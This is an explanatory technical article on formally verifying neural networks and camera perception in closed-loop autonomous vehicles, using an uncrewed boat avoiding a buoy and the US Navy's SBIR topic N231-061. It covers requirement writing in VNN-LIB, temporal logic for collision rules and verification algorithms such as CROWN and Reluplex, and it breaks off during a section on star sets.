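# Automated verification toolboxes for neural networks and computer vision in closed-loop autonomous systems, with application to marine vehicles

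## The closed loop, the guarantee sought and the Navy's request

Formal verification of a neural network means proving by computation that the network meets a requirement for every input in a specified set, including inputs nobody thought to test. Engineers want such proofs because networks now interpret camera images in cars, aircraft and boats, and in some designs also choose the steering command, yet nobody can predict a network's output for a new image by looking at its weights. A verification toolbox packages the proof methods as software, usually with simulation and monitoring, so that engineers who are not specialists in proofs can use them. In January 2023 the US Navy asked small companies to build one for vehicles that rely on neural networks and computer vision. The request covered both the single network and the whole moving vehicle, and much of the difficulty lies in extending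 proofs about the network to the vehicle.

### A boat, a camera and a buoy

A small uncrewed boat with one forward-facing camera must pass a moored buoy ahead of it with at least 10 metres to spare. Five times a second, it repeats the same cycle. The camera records an image, which is a grid of numbers. A perception network uses the image to estimate where the buoy is, such as 60 metres away and dead ahead. A controller, which may be another network or a page of ordinary code, turns that estimate into a rudder angle and a throttle setting. The rudder swings the stern, the hull starts to turn after some delay, and wind and waves also push the boat. A fifth of a second after the last image, the camera records the next one from a slightly different position and heading.

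This cycle is the closed loop. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, write it for a car as a single equation, and it fits the boat without change:

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, g(h(xₜ, e)))

The state xₜ holds the boat's position, heading and speed at step t, and e describes the environment (light, fog, rain). The function h covers the camera and the perception network, g is the controller, and f is the plant, meaning the equations of motion of the hull and the water around it. To define safety, someone names a set of unsafe states (for the boat, every state less than 10 metres from the buoy), a set of starting states and a set of environments. The system is safe if no run from any of those starting states, in any of those environments, enters the unsafe set. Miao and colleagues leave it to domain experts to decide which environmental factors belong in e, which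 is a lot to ask of them, especially at sea.

The equation also shows why recorded images are a poor substitute for the vehicle. An error in h changes the command, which changes the next state and therefore the next image. A recording contains only images from the path the boat took, and a boat that misjudges the buoy soon leaves that path.

### What a network computes, and what tests miss

The simplest neural networks are stacks of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, computes weighted sums z = Wx + b, and applies a simple function to each sum to produce the input to the next layer. Training adjusts W, a table of weights, and b, a list of offsets, until the network's outputs fit the training examples. The most common choice of function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which outputs zero when the sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise. This makes the whole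 network a piecewise linear function, meaning that its graph consists of flat pieces joined at their edges.

Nothing guarantees that a test will land on every piece. Here is a network with one input x between 0 and 1 and three ReLU units:

y = 1000·ReLU(x − 0.500) − 2000·ReLU(x − 0.501) + 1000·ReLU(x − 0.502)

Suppose the requirement is that y stays below 0.5. An engineer tests x = 0, 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and all 101 tests return exactly 0. But at x = 0.501 the output is 1, because the network has a spike two thousandths wide that lies between two test points. Training can produce such a spike because it pushes the network towards the right outputs only at the training examples and constrains the outputs between them indirectly. Finer testing doesn't solve the problem for images, because there are too many to test. A colour image of 255 by 255 pixels contains 195,075 numbers, each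 with 256 possible brightness levels, so the number of possible images is about 470,000 digits long.

Such spikes occur in real networks. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues examined an image classifier of that input size, which Boeing had trained to tell people and vehicles from unfamiliar objects. The classifier was not strong, with an overall error rate of 30%, but they randomly picked 20 images from those it classified correctly, so every one was a passed test. They then searched for small pixel changes that would alter the label, with a limit of two hours per image. When each pixel value could move by at most 0.0001, they proved that all 20 labels held. At 0.001, they proved 6, found changes that altered the label for 2 and ran out of time on 12. At 0.01, they proved none, found such changes for 10 and ran out of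 time on the other 10. In one case, the change made the classifier report a vehicle as an unfamiliar object.

### An accurate detector in an unsafe loop

The check on the Boeing classifier concerns a component property, which is a requirement on the inputs and outputs of one network. Kouvaros and colleagues define the general problem as checking whether a network f maps every input in a set X to an output in a set Y of acceptable outputs. For the boat, X might be all images that differ by at most a small amount from one photograph of the buoy, and Y all range estimates within 2 metres of the true range. A closed-loop requirement, such as never coming within 10 metres of the buoy, concerns the boat's path and does not refer to any network.

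Neither one implies the other. For example, suppose the boat is travelling straight at the buoy at 8 metres per second. The hull takes 2 seconds to respond to the rudder and then accelerates sideways at 1 metre per second squared. The boat needs to move 10 metres sideways, which takes about 4.5 seconds after the delay, so it has to start turning roughly 52 metres out. Its perception network detects every buoy within 40 metres, never raises a false alarm and estimates range perfectly. But at the first detection the boat has only 5 seconds left, 2 of which pass before the hull responds, so it has moved only 4.5 metres sideways when it draws level with the buoy.

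A detector with a higher miss rate can do better here. Suppose it detects the buoy from 80 metres away but misses it in one image out of ten, and the controller remembers the last position it received. The boat then has 28 metres, or 3.5 seconds, to spare, so the detector can miss up to 17 images in a row before the turn comes too late. Misses are not independent, because spray on the lens or glare from a low sun can hide the buoy for several seconds. If they were independent, the probability of 18 in a row would be one in a billion billion. An average miss rate doesn't measure how long a blackout lasts, so the requirement on the detector should limit the length of a blackout. We can derive this limit only by working back from the hull to the detector.

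The same split appears in studies of road and air vehicles. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) found that the failure rate of the driving policy dominated the risk of accidents in its model. When perception worked correctly, the risk depended entirely on how often the policy failed. That result depends on the assumption that perception fails with a probability between one in a million and one in ten thousand, and a camera in sea haze may fail far more often. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, instead studied the effect of perception errors. They proved that a class of vehicle control loops stays stable even when the detector sometimes misses objects and its measurements are noisy, and applied the result to adaptive cruise control. They model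 the misses and the noise as two standard random processes, so the proof covers detectors whose errors behave like those processes.

Which errors matter also depends on the loop. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) separates errors that make an unsafe situation look safe, such as a missed object or an overestimated distance, from errors that make a safe situation look unsafe, such as a phantom object. A car that misses an object may fail to brake, and one that reacts to a phantom brakes unnecessarily. A phantom buoy would make the boat swerve unnecessarily, which is harmless in open water but may not be in a narrow channel. Corso, Katz and colleagues (2022), in *Risk-Driven Design of Perception Systems*, accounted for such differences when training the network. They calculated how much each possible perception error would add to the risk of the whole system and penalised the network in proportion.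 On a simulated task in which an aircraft must see and avoid other traffic, collision risk was 37% lower than with a baseline system.

Engineers can also repair the loop around a faulty detector without changing the detector. Miao and colleagues collected 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios in which standard vision networks had led the car into an unsafe state. They added a module that computes which true states could have produced the current estimate and acts on the most dangerous one. The car stayed safe in 33 of the 45 scenarios. Miao and colleagues attributed the other 12 failures to sets of possible states that did not contain the true one.

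### Proof, statistical bound and test

Verification tools differ in what their answers guarantee. A counterexample is a specific input, or a specific run of the vehicle, that breaks the requirement. A method is sound if it never reports a requirement as proved when it is false. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles the question with a proof or a counterexample. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answers "unknown" to everything is sound. Completeness can take a lot of computing time. Kouvaros and colleagues used a sound and complete verifier called Venus with a two-hour limit, and it timed out 10 times at the largest pixel change. The underlying problem is NP-complete, which in practice means that the time needed for the worst cases grows quickly with the size of the network.

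Tools often run faster by computing an overapproximation, a set that certainly contains the true one but may be larger. For example, suppose a network computes y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Only one of the two units can be on at a time, so y never exceeds 1. A quick calculation that bounds each unit separately gives each a maximum of 1, and so places y between 0 and 2. This bound is enough to prove that y ≤ 3 but not that y ≤ 1.5, although both are true. Better bounding algorithms exist, and most of the work on single networks goes into them. The same reasoning applies to the boat. If a set that contains every state the boat could reach stays clear of the buoy, so does the boat. If the set touches the 10-metre circle, the engineer learns very little, because the boat may still be safe.

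Even a complete method may not be possible for whole vehicles. Kouvaros and colleagues note that requirements on behaviour over time are often undecidable, which means that no algorithm can settle every case. Closed-loop tools therefore tend to check a limited number of steps, which for the boat might be the next 300 cycles, or one minute.

The resulting evidence is of three kinds. One is a test, which shows what happened on one input or one run. A failed test is a counterexample and is enough to disprove the guarantee, but a passed test doesn't establish what happens on any other input.

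A statistical bound gives a maximum failure rate, at a stated confidence. If 300 independent runs all succeed under conditions drawn at random from those in which the boat will operate, the engineer can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of runs fail. The output of the three-unit network above breaks the limit on a thousandth of all inputs, so 300 random tests would miss the spike about three times in four, and the claim "fewer than 1%" would still be true. The bound also stops applying when the conditions change, because the runs no longer represent them.

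A proof covers every case in the stated set, however rare, but only for a mathematical model of the vehicle. It does not cover a hull that turns more slowly than the model's equations predict.

Real arguments combine proof with checks against data. Miao and colleagues build on earlier work that bounds the error of a perception network by a set of possible outputs for each true state. A program-analysis tool then proves that the vehicle stays safe as long as the network's outputs stay inside these sets. The researchers could only check this condition against recorded data, because the perception software and its dependence on the weather were too complicated to analyse. The conclusion that the vehicle is safe is therefore only as strong as that check.

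### Navy topic N231-061

The Navy's request, number N231-061, is titled "Verification of Intelligent Autonomous Systems Containing Artificial Intelligence Components". It came from the Office of Naval Research, and the full text is in the Department of the Navy's *23.1 Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) Proposal Submission Instructions*. The objective is a "user-friendly toolbox" of methods for verifying neural networks and computer vision, both as individual components and at the level of the closed-loop system. The methods should be as automated and scalable as possible and should help the user with complex systems in difficult naval environments. HigherGov, a contracts website, lists the request under the same title, with a posting date of 11 January 2023 and a deadline of 8 March.

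SBIR stands for Small Business Innovation Research, a federal programme that Congress created in 1982. Agencies that spend $100 million or more a year on outside research must reserve 3.2% of that money for it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Small Business Research Programs Reauthorized After Six-Month Lapse* (2026). The programme's authority lapsed in autumn 2025, and an April 2026 law renewed it until September 2031. A firm needs fewer than 500 employees to qualify and keeps the rights to what it invents, according to *What Is the Purpose of the SBIR and STTR Programs?* by the Small Business Administration, which coordinates the programme. Phase I pays for a feasibility study and Phase II for a prototype. Phase III, the move to market, brings no SBIR money, but agencies can then buy from the firm without a competition, according to the Congressional Research Service's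 *Small Business Research Programs* (2025).

Phase I of N231-061 provided at most $140,000 for six months, with an option of $100,000 for six more. The Navy asked for a correspondingly small amount of work: a plan for the toolbox, a first version with a few methods, and experiments in low-fidelity simulation. Phase II calls for a broad set of methods, naval use cases in medium-fidelity simulation, comparison with benchmarks and, if feasible, trials on inexpensive uncrewed vehicles.

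The Navy's request describes three uses. The safety-critical case is aerial refuelling, in which a tanker trails a hose ending in a stabilising basket, and an uncrewed aircraft must find the basket by computer vision, fly a probe into it and hold position during the transfer. The whole task is a closed-loop problem. The mission-critical case is an undersea vehicle that searches an area with a colour camera and sidescan sonar, which builds an image of the seabed from echoes to either side. Its networks identify the type of bottom, find and classify objects on it and determine their orientation. Much of what one would want to prove in this case concerns the networks by themselves. The time-critical case is the mapping of a changing coastal area, without GPS and within a set time, by vehicles cheap enough to lose. Networks might also choose where such a vehicle explores next, so a wrong map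 can send it to the wrong place. None of the three cases involves a surface boat, though the Navy lists uncrewed surface vehicles among the eventual users.

The Department of the Navy sorts existing methods into three families. The first converts the network into a symbolic form, or approximates it with one, and proves properties of that form. A typical goal is to show that no adversarial example exists, meaning no slightly altered input that flips the output. The second makes verification part of training, so that the network learns the desired properties. The third works at the level of the system and guards against outputs that would lead to unsafe states. It includes runtime shielding, in which a separate program blocks or replaces unsafe commands, and barrier certificates, which are mathematical functions that show the system cannot cross from safe states into unsafe ones. The Navy also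 puts reward shaping in this family, which is odd because adjusting the rewards from which a network learns encourages good behaviour but does not guarantee it. The list does not include statistical bounds.

The text then names three weaknesses of these methods, which are the reason for the request. First, the methods may be unable to express a naval problem of realistic size and scope, or to scale to it. The Boeing classifier had roughly 100,000 units, and two hours was often too short to settle a question about a single photograph. Second, many methods require too much manual work, to the point where users must tailor a proof to each new application. Third, the methods can constrain a design too conservatively. A loose overapproximation might force the designer to halve the boat's speed for no physical reason, and a controller that stops at every doubtful image is safe but useless. Miao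 and colleagues measured this effect for their cruise-control module and found that the corrected runs took 2.8% longer on average.

The Navy cites works from 2017 to 2020, so its complaints describe the tools of about that time. It gave no figures with these complaints for network size, running time or acceptable loss of performance, and made choosing the metrics one of the contractor's tasks in Phase I.

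## Writing requirements that a verifier can check

The Navy's first complaint was that existing methods may be unable to express a realistic naval problem. Mariners state their requirements in sentences, which someone has to translate into the numerical inequalities that a verifier accepts. If the translation is wrong, proving the inequalities doesn't show that the system meets the original requirement.

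### From an English sentence to a query

A boat's controller might be required never to command a turn to port when another vessel is close on the starboard bow. The controller is a neural network with four inputs: the other vessel's distance, its bearing, its course relative to the boat's own, and the boat's speed. It outputs one rudder command y between −1 (full port) and +1 (full starboard). The engineer first has to define "close" and "starboard bow", for example as distances of 100 to 900 metres and bearings of 10 to 45 degrees to the right of the bow.

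Networks train better on inputs of similar size, so the software around the network rescales each quantity, such as a distance in metres or an angle in degrees, before passing it in. Distances from 0 to 5,000 metres become numbers from 0 to 1, so 900 metres becomes 900 / 5,000 = 0.18.

| Quantity | Range in the requirement | Scaling | Range at the network's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 to 900 m | divide by 5,000 | 0.02 to 0.18 |
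| Bearing | 10° to 45° to starboard | divide by 180 | 0.055 to 0.25 |
| Relative course | −180° to 180° (any) | divide by 180 | −1 to 1 |
| Own speed | 2 to 8 m/s | divide by 10 | 0.2 to 0.8 |

Ten degrees comes to 0.0555…, which the engineer rounds down because rounding up to 0.056 would leave bearings just above 10 degrees outside the proof.

The requirement is that y ≥ 0 for every input in these ranges. A verifier looks for a counterexample, so the query describes the opposite: an input in these ranges with y < 0. In the query language VNN-LIB 2.0, after a line giving the version, it looks like this:

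```
(declare-network steering
  (declare-input X real [4])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(assert (>= X[0] 0.02))
(assert (<= X[0] 0.18))
(assert (>= X[1] 0.055))
(assert (<= X[1] 0.25))
(assert (>= X[2] -1.0))
(assert (<= X[2] 1.0))
(assert (>= X[3] 0.2))
(assert (<= X[3] 0.8))
(assert (< Y[0] 0.0))
```

If the solver finds four numbers that satisfy every line, it returns them as an encounter in which the boat turns to port. If it proves that no such numbers exist, it reports the query as unsatisfiable, and the requirement holds for the whole set. If P stands for the input ranges, Q for the requirement on the output and f for the network, then "for all x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x))" is true exactly when no x satisfies both P(x) and not Q(f(x)).

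The engineer writing the query has to do this negation by hand, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. It is easy to get wrong. If the last line were y ≥ 0, the solver would return "satisfiable" as soon as it found one encounter without a turn to port, which proves almost nothing. An "unsatisfiable" result can also mislead, because if the engineer accidentally swaps the two distance limits, no input satisfies them and the query is unsatisfiable whatever the network does.

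The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, has the same form. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. Its network takes five measurements of an encounter and picks one of five advisories. Its designers wrote nine properties for the system. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is directly ahead and approaching.

### The two files, and what VNN-LIB 2.0 changes

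The network is in a separate file from the query above, usually in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) format, which stores a network as a graph of operations with their weights. Keeping the files separate lets engineers verify the same network file that they install on the vehicle. Verifiers commonly accept this pair of files, and VNN-COMP, the annual competition between verifiers, uses it too.

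The first version of VNN-LIB had no formal grammar, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) reports that solver developers ended up with incompatible variants. A query could refer to only one network, with one input and one output. It also could not specify whether numbers were exact real numbers or the rounded floating-point numbers that computers use. This matters for soundness because many verifiers reason about real numbers, while the boat's computer rounds at every step. Cordeiro and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who found floating-point inputs that break properties proved over the reals. ONNX is also loosely specified. Its documentation describes the convolution operator, a standard step in image networks, in one sentence with no mathematics.

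Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, which appeared in May 2026, works around ONNX's lack of a mathematical definition with what Roy and colleagues call a network theory. This is a list of everything VNN-LIB needs from a network format: its number types, its way of writing arrays and networks, and the function that each network computes. Filling in the list for a particular release of ONNX gives a complete definition of the query language for that release. If ONNX changes, only the filled-in list changes. ONNX still lacks its own definition, and a working group set up in 2024 to write one for safety-related systems has not announced a release date.

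The new type system requires a declared number type for every input and output in a query, and it rejects comparisons between different types. The query above uses the type "real", which lets the solver ignore rounding. Anyone who chooses this type accepts that the answer may be unsound. An engineer who wants a guarantee for the network as it runs would write "float32" and need a solver that handles rounding.

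The semantics precisely define a query as the question of whether, for the given networks, some input makes every assertion true. Roy and colleagues wrote the whole standard in Agda, an interactive theorem prover that checks definitions and proofs written by people. Agda confirms that the standard is consistent, but not that any solver follows it. Developers can use the Agda definition as the basis for proving that a solver does.

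Queries can now include several networks, or the same network twice. This allows requirements that compare two situations, such as "the boat never turns less sharply when the other vessel is nearer". In the first version, the engineer could express such a requirement only by merging two copies of the network into one file, so the verifier checked a different file from the one used on the boat.

### From metres to normalised numbers

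The number 0.18 means 900 metres only while the boat's software divides distances by 5,000. Suppose someone fits a longer-range radar, changes the divisor to 10,000 and retrains the network. The old query still runs and may still come back unsatisfiable, but 0.02 to 0.18 now means 200 to 1,800 metres. The proof no longer covers vessels between 100 and 200 metres away, and nothing in either file would reveal this.

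Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2024), in *Vehicle*, call the missing link between the two kinds of statement the embedding gap. They divide a proof about a whole system into three parts:

1. Any controller that meets a requirement stated in metres keeps the system safe.
2. Any network that meets a certain requirement on scaled numbers also meets the requirement in metres, once the scaling code surrounds it.
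3. The trained network meets the requirement on scaled numbers.

Neural network verifiers handle part 3, sometimes for networks with millions of units. Theorem provers suit part 1, but the largest network verified entirely inside one had a few hundred units. Neither kind of tool suits part 2, so engineers tend to write the requirement separately for each tool and trust that the versions agree.

Vehicle is a language and compiler for part 2. Daggitt and colleagues demonstrate it on a car that a neural network keeps on a straight road 6 metres wide in a gusting crosswind. The requirement for the system is that the car never leaves the road, provided that the wind speed shifts by at most 1 unit per step and the position sensor is never off by more than 0.25. In Agda, they proved by induction over the steps that this follows from one inequality about the controller c. For a current reading x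 and a previous reading y, both within 3.25 metres of the centre line:

|c(x, y) + 2x − y| < 1.25

The engineer writes this inequality in metres, together with the scaling function (x + 4) / 8, which maps −4 to 4 metres onto 0 to 1. The compiler generates the query in scaled numbers, and can also generate a training penalty that pushes the network towards meeting the requirement. Once a verifier has proved the query, Vehicle passes the result back to Agda. The finished proof covers runs of any length, which is rare for a closed loop, but the car's equations of motion are only a few additions.

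Even with Vehicle, the engineer must ensure that the boat's code applies the scaling declared in the specification. Cordeiro and colleagues say that Vehicle also connects to far fewer verifiers than CAISAR, a platform with a similar aim. They describe another form of the gap, which affects inputs that are not measurements. A yes-or-no input, such as whether the other vessel is under sail, becomes 0 or 1, but verifiers work faster if the query allows every value in between. A counterexample may then give this input a value of 0.97, which does not describe any possible vessel. Camera images are even harder to specify, because nobody can write "a vessel on the starboard bow" as a range of brightness for each pixel.

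### Requirements over time

The rudder query concerns a single instant. A network that always holds the rudder amidships (y = 0) satisfies it and may still run the boat into the other vessel. For behaviour over time, engineers use temporal logic, which adds operators for time to the ordinary "and", "or", "not" and "if". G φ ("globally") means that φ holds at every future step, F φ ("finally") that it holds at one future step at least, and φ U ψ ("until") that φ holds until ψ does. A subscript restricts an operator to an interval. The requirement to stay 10 metres from the buoy for the next minute, with d for the distance in metres, is

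G₍₀,₆₀₎ (d ≥ 10)

Signal temporal logic, a version of temporal logic for measured quantities, also gives each run a margin. For this formula, the margin is the smallest value of d − 10 during the minute, so a boat whose closest distance is 13 metres gets +3 and one whose closest distance is 6 metres gets −4. In *Staying on Spec*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) computed upper and lower limits on such margins over all the states that another vessel is likely to reach, and tested the method on a physical vessel testbed.

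The most developed maritime formulas concern the COLREGs, the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea. When two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its starboard side must give way. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, formalise this duty as follows, with the names slightly shortened:

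G ( persistent_crossing ⇒ ( F₍₀, t_react + t_man₎ crossing_manoeuvre ∧ F₍t_react, t_react + 2·t_man₎ ¬collision_possible ) )

In a crossing encounter, the other vessel lies to the boat's right, between the edge of a narrow front sector and 112.5 degrees from the bow, points towards the boat's left, and is on a collision course. The encounter is persistent if it is just beginning and would last for the reaction time t_react with both vessels holding course and speed. The boat must then make a large turn to the right within t_react plus a manoeuvring time t_man, and the danger of collision must end within t_man. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses the same structure for crossing, head-on and overtaking encounters, and changes mainly the parameters.

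These parameters do not carry over from one vessel to another. Dietrich and colleagues count an encounter as requiring evasive action if it persists from 1 to 2.5 seconds ahead. This window suits their model vessels, which have a top speed of 0.4 metres per second, but would be useless on a cargo ship.

### Words that resist formalisation

*Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020), a paper on road traffic, separates codification, which turns a rule into a logical formula, from concretisation, which gives its terms definite values. At sea, concretisation is the harder step. Rule 8 of the COLREGs, as reproduced in *Aeolus Ocean* (2023), a paper on a simulator for uncrewed boats, requires action in "ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and a "substantial" change of course. Rule 6 requires a "safe speed" at all times. According to *Review of Explainable Decision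 Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025), "safe distance" and even "shall give way" also lack a standard quantitative definition.

Researchers deal with these words in different ways. *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13-17* (2019) aims to quantify them. *Risk-based implementation of COLREGs for autonomous surface vehicles using deep reinforcement learning* (2021) leaves out Rules 6 and 8 as too hard to quantify and covers only Rules 14 to 16. Krasowski and Althoff reduce "safe speed" to a fixed maximum that their simulated boat cannot exceed, so they do not check the rule. But a safe speed under Rule 6 depends on the circumstances, and a speed that is safe on a clear day may not be safe in fog.

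Krasowski and Althoff also found two places where the COLREGs contain nothing to formalise. A vessel in imminent danger must act to minimise the risk of collision, but the rules do not define minimal risk, so they could not verify that their emergency manoeuvres achieve it. With three vessels, the boat may have to hold its course for one and turn away from another, and the rules do not resolve this conflict. Their guarantee therefore covers two power-driven vessels on the open sea. In their numerical tests, the learned controller always complied with the formalised rules and never collided. However, a court would not be bound by their value of t_react when deciding whether a real turn came in ample time. An experienced mariner should approve the numbers in the formula, whether an engineer or a language model drafts it.

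### Whether the checked properties are the ones that matter

For networks that take images, engineers usually check a much simpler property, the one in the Boeing study. A network f is robust around an image x₀ if small changes to the image cause only small changes in the output:

‖x − x₀‖ ≤ ε ⇒ ‖f(x) − f(x₀)‖ ≤ δ

For a classifier, the second condition becomes "the label stays the same". Critics object that this has little to do with safety, because a network that reports open water for every image is perfectly robust. Haze also changes most pixels by far more than a typical ε, so some researchers describe the weather as a set of images.

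The property also covers only images close to those the engineer already has. Ideally, a requirement would cover every image the camera will capture in service, but as Cordeiro and colleagues note, nobody has a precise mathematical definition of that set. In *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation*, Bukhari, Flinkow and colleagues (2024) used 385 photographs of a LEGO road to train a small camera-steered robot's network to find the centre of the path in an image 112 pixels wide. They concluded that checks around such photographs give no real guarantee for unseen data. Even the local checks gave ranges too wide to be useful. For pixel changes of at most 0.001 on a normalised scale, the tool NNV placed the centre of the path between pixels 9 and 107, and for changes of up to 0.01, between 1 and 112. These ranges could mean that the network is sensitive to small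 changes, as Bukhari and colleagues inferred, or that the overapproximation was loose.

Some counterexamples are not errors. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that the verifier altered until the network read it as a 6, and the altered digit does look like a 6. They call this a false positive because a domain expert would accept the new label. To estimate how common false positives are, they replaced the expert with a panel of other networks and accepted any label that about 30% of the panel chose. For one digit classifier, the panel marked 48 of 695 counterexamples (6.9%) as false positives. The researchers then inspected the images themselves, removing some of the panel's false positives and adding others it had missed. Their counts come to 79 (11.4%), although the paper reports 12.86%. For one classifier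 of small photographs, the corrected share was about 5.7%.

They then relaxed the requirement so that the network could return any label the panel accepted for the original image. By manual count, false positives fell to 22 of 682. But the verifier could prove the relaxed requirement for only 307 of 993 images, up from 294. For this classifier, the wording of the requirement explains a small part of the failures, and nearly nine in ten of the original counterexamples were real mistakes. The share of false positives may be higher at sea, where even an expert may be unable to tell whether a distant shape in haze is a buoy or a small boat.

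Robustness is a poor substitute for a requirement such as the rudder rule, as the critics say. But engineers can write the rudder rule only because the controller's inputs are distances, angles and speeds. The rule's quality also depends on the engineer's judgement. As written above, it forbids a turn to port even when the other vessel is moving away and the turn would be harmless.

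## Proving a property of a single network

The rudder rule and the robustness property lead to the same question: can any input in a stated set produce a forbidden output? This network is small enough to answer it by hand with each of the main methods:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

Both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the claim is that y stays below 2.5. This is true because y never exceeds 2, but a verifier has to prove it without trying every input.

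### Bounding the output

Interval arithmetic, the method that takes the least computation, passes a lower and an upper limit through each operation in turn. The two sums, z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − x₂, each lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4. This bound doesn't prove the claim. It is loose because the first unit reaches 2 only when x₂ = 1 and the second only when x₂ = −1, so they cannot both reach 2 at once.

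A linear relaxation bounds each ReLU with a straight line instead of a number. Suppose z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above it. The graph of ReLU(z) runs flat from l to 0 and then rises to the point (u, u). The straight line between its two ends never lies below it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

With l = −2 and u = 2, this becomes ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Adding the two units gives

y ≤ z₁/2 + z₂/2 + 2 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

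The lines keep z₁ and z₂ as expressions in the inputs, so x₂ cancels. A bound of 3 is better than 4, but still too high.

CROWN, a method from 2018, extends this calculation to networks with many layers by working backwards:

1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last layer's ReLU units.
2. Replace each ReLU with a line. For an upper bound on the output, a unit with a positive weight gets the line above its graph, and a unit with a negative weight gets a line below it.
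3. Substitute z = Wx + b, which turns the expression into a weighted sum of the previous layer's units, and repeat until only the network's inputs remain.
4. Set each input to whichever end of its range makes the expression largest.

Units whose sum cannot change sign need no relaxation, because they are either always zero or always equal to their sum. The others are called unstable. To find l and u for a hidden unit, CROWN runs the same backward pass starting from that unit, so a deep network needs many passes.

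The line αz lies below the graph of ReLU(z) for every slope α from 0 to 1. CROWN picks 0 or 1 by a simple rule, while a later version, alpha-CROWN, searches for the best slope for each unit. In the example, setting α = 1 for both units gives the lower bound y ≥ z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁ ≥ −2. Setting α = ½ gives −1, and α = 0 gives 0, which is exact. In a deep network the best slopes differ from unit to unit, and alpha-CROWN adjusts them together by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights.

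### Splitting into cases

When the bounds are too loose, a verifier can split the problem and bound each part. This is branch and bound, and Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, describe it as the basis of most modern verifiers. A common way to split is to fix the sign of one unit's sum, which removes the bend from its graph. In the example:

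- If z₁ < 0, the first unit outputs 0 and y = ReLU(z₂) ≤ 2. This case is proved.
- If z₁ ≥ 0, then y ≤ z₁ + z₂/2 + 1 = 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 1 ≤ 3, which is too loose, so the verifier splits again on the sign of z₂.
  - If z₂ < 0, then y = x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2.
  - If z₂ ≥ 0, then y = (x₁ + x₂) + (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₁ ≤ 2.

Checking three cases proves the claim. The method is complete for ReLU networks because fixing the sign of every ReLU's input makes the network linear, so a linear program can decide that case exactly.

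A verifier can also split the input ranges. If it cuts the range of x₂ into four equal parts, the same relaxation gives y ≤ 2.4 for the two outer parts and y ≤ 2.3 for the two inner ones, which again proves the claim. Splitting works well for controllers with a handful of inputs, but it is infeasible for an image in which thousands of pixels can change, because halving the range of each of n pixels produces 2ⁿ parts.

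After a split, the verifier has extra information that the plain backward pass doesn't use. beta-CROWN adds it with multipliers. Suppose the requirement concerned y + x₁, and consider the case in which both sums are negative. Then y = 0, and the input ranges alone give y + x₁ ≤ 1. Subtracting a positive multiple of a negative number can only raise the total, so for any β₁ and β₂ of at least 0,

y + x₁ ≤ x₁ − β₁(x₁ + x₂) − β₂(x₁ − x₂)

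With both multipliers at ½, the right-hand side is 0, so the bound drops from 1 to 0.

Every permitted choice of α and β gives a valid bound, so the search for good values can stop at any time without losing soundness. Each step of the search consists mainly of large matrix multiplications, as in training, so a graphics processor can run it for many cases at once. Solving a separate linear program for each case is harder to parallelize. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN combines α-CROWN and β-CROWN with branch and bound.

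A verifier can also shrink the region before splitting it. In the example, the relaxation gave y ≤ x₁ + 2, so a counterexample with y ≥ 2.5 would need x₁ ≥ 0.5, and the verifier can discard the rest of the input range. On what remains, both sums lie between −0.5 and 2, the relaxation becomes ReLU(z) ≤ 0.8z + 0.4, and y ≤ 1.6x₁ + 0.8 ≤ 2.4, which proves the claim without a split. *CLIP-and-Verify* (Zhou, 2025) reports that this kind of clipping removed up to 96% of the subproblems in some instances.

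### Constraint solving and star sets

Reluplex, published in 2017, and its successor Marabou search for numbers that satisfy the negated claim. They describe the network by linear equations and inequalities plus a list of ReLU conditions. Suppose the two units have outputs a₁ and a₂, so that y = a₁ + a₂, and the query is whether y ≥ 2.5 is possible. Reluplex first sets the ReLU conditions aside and solves the rest with the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. It might return x₁ = x₂ = 0, a₁ = 2 and a₂ = 0.5. This breaks the first ReLU condition, because z₁ is 0 while a₁ is 2. Raising z₁ to 2 repairs it but forces x₁ = x₂ = 1, which makes z₂ = 0. Then a₂ has to drop to 0, and y falls to 2. When such repairs keep failing, Reluplex splits the unit into its two cases. Postponing the splits helps when a few repairs settle the query.

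A star set describes all the values that a layer can produce. It consists of a centre c, some directions v₁ to vₘ and a list of linear inequalities on the coefficients:

{ c + s₁v₁ + … + sₘvₘ : Cs ≤ d }

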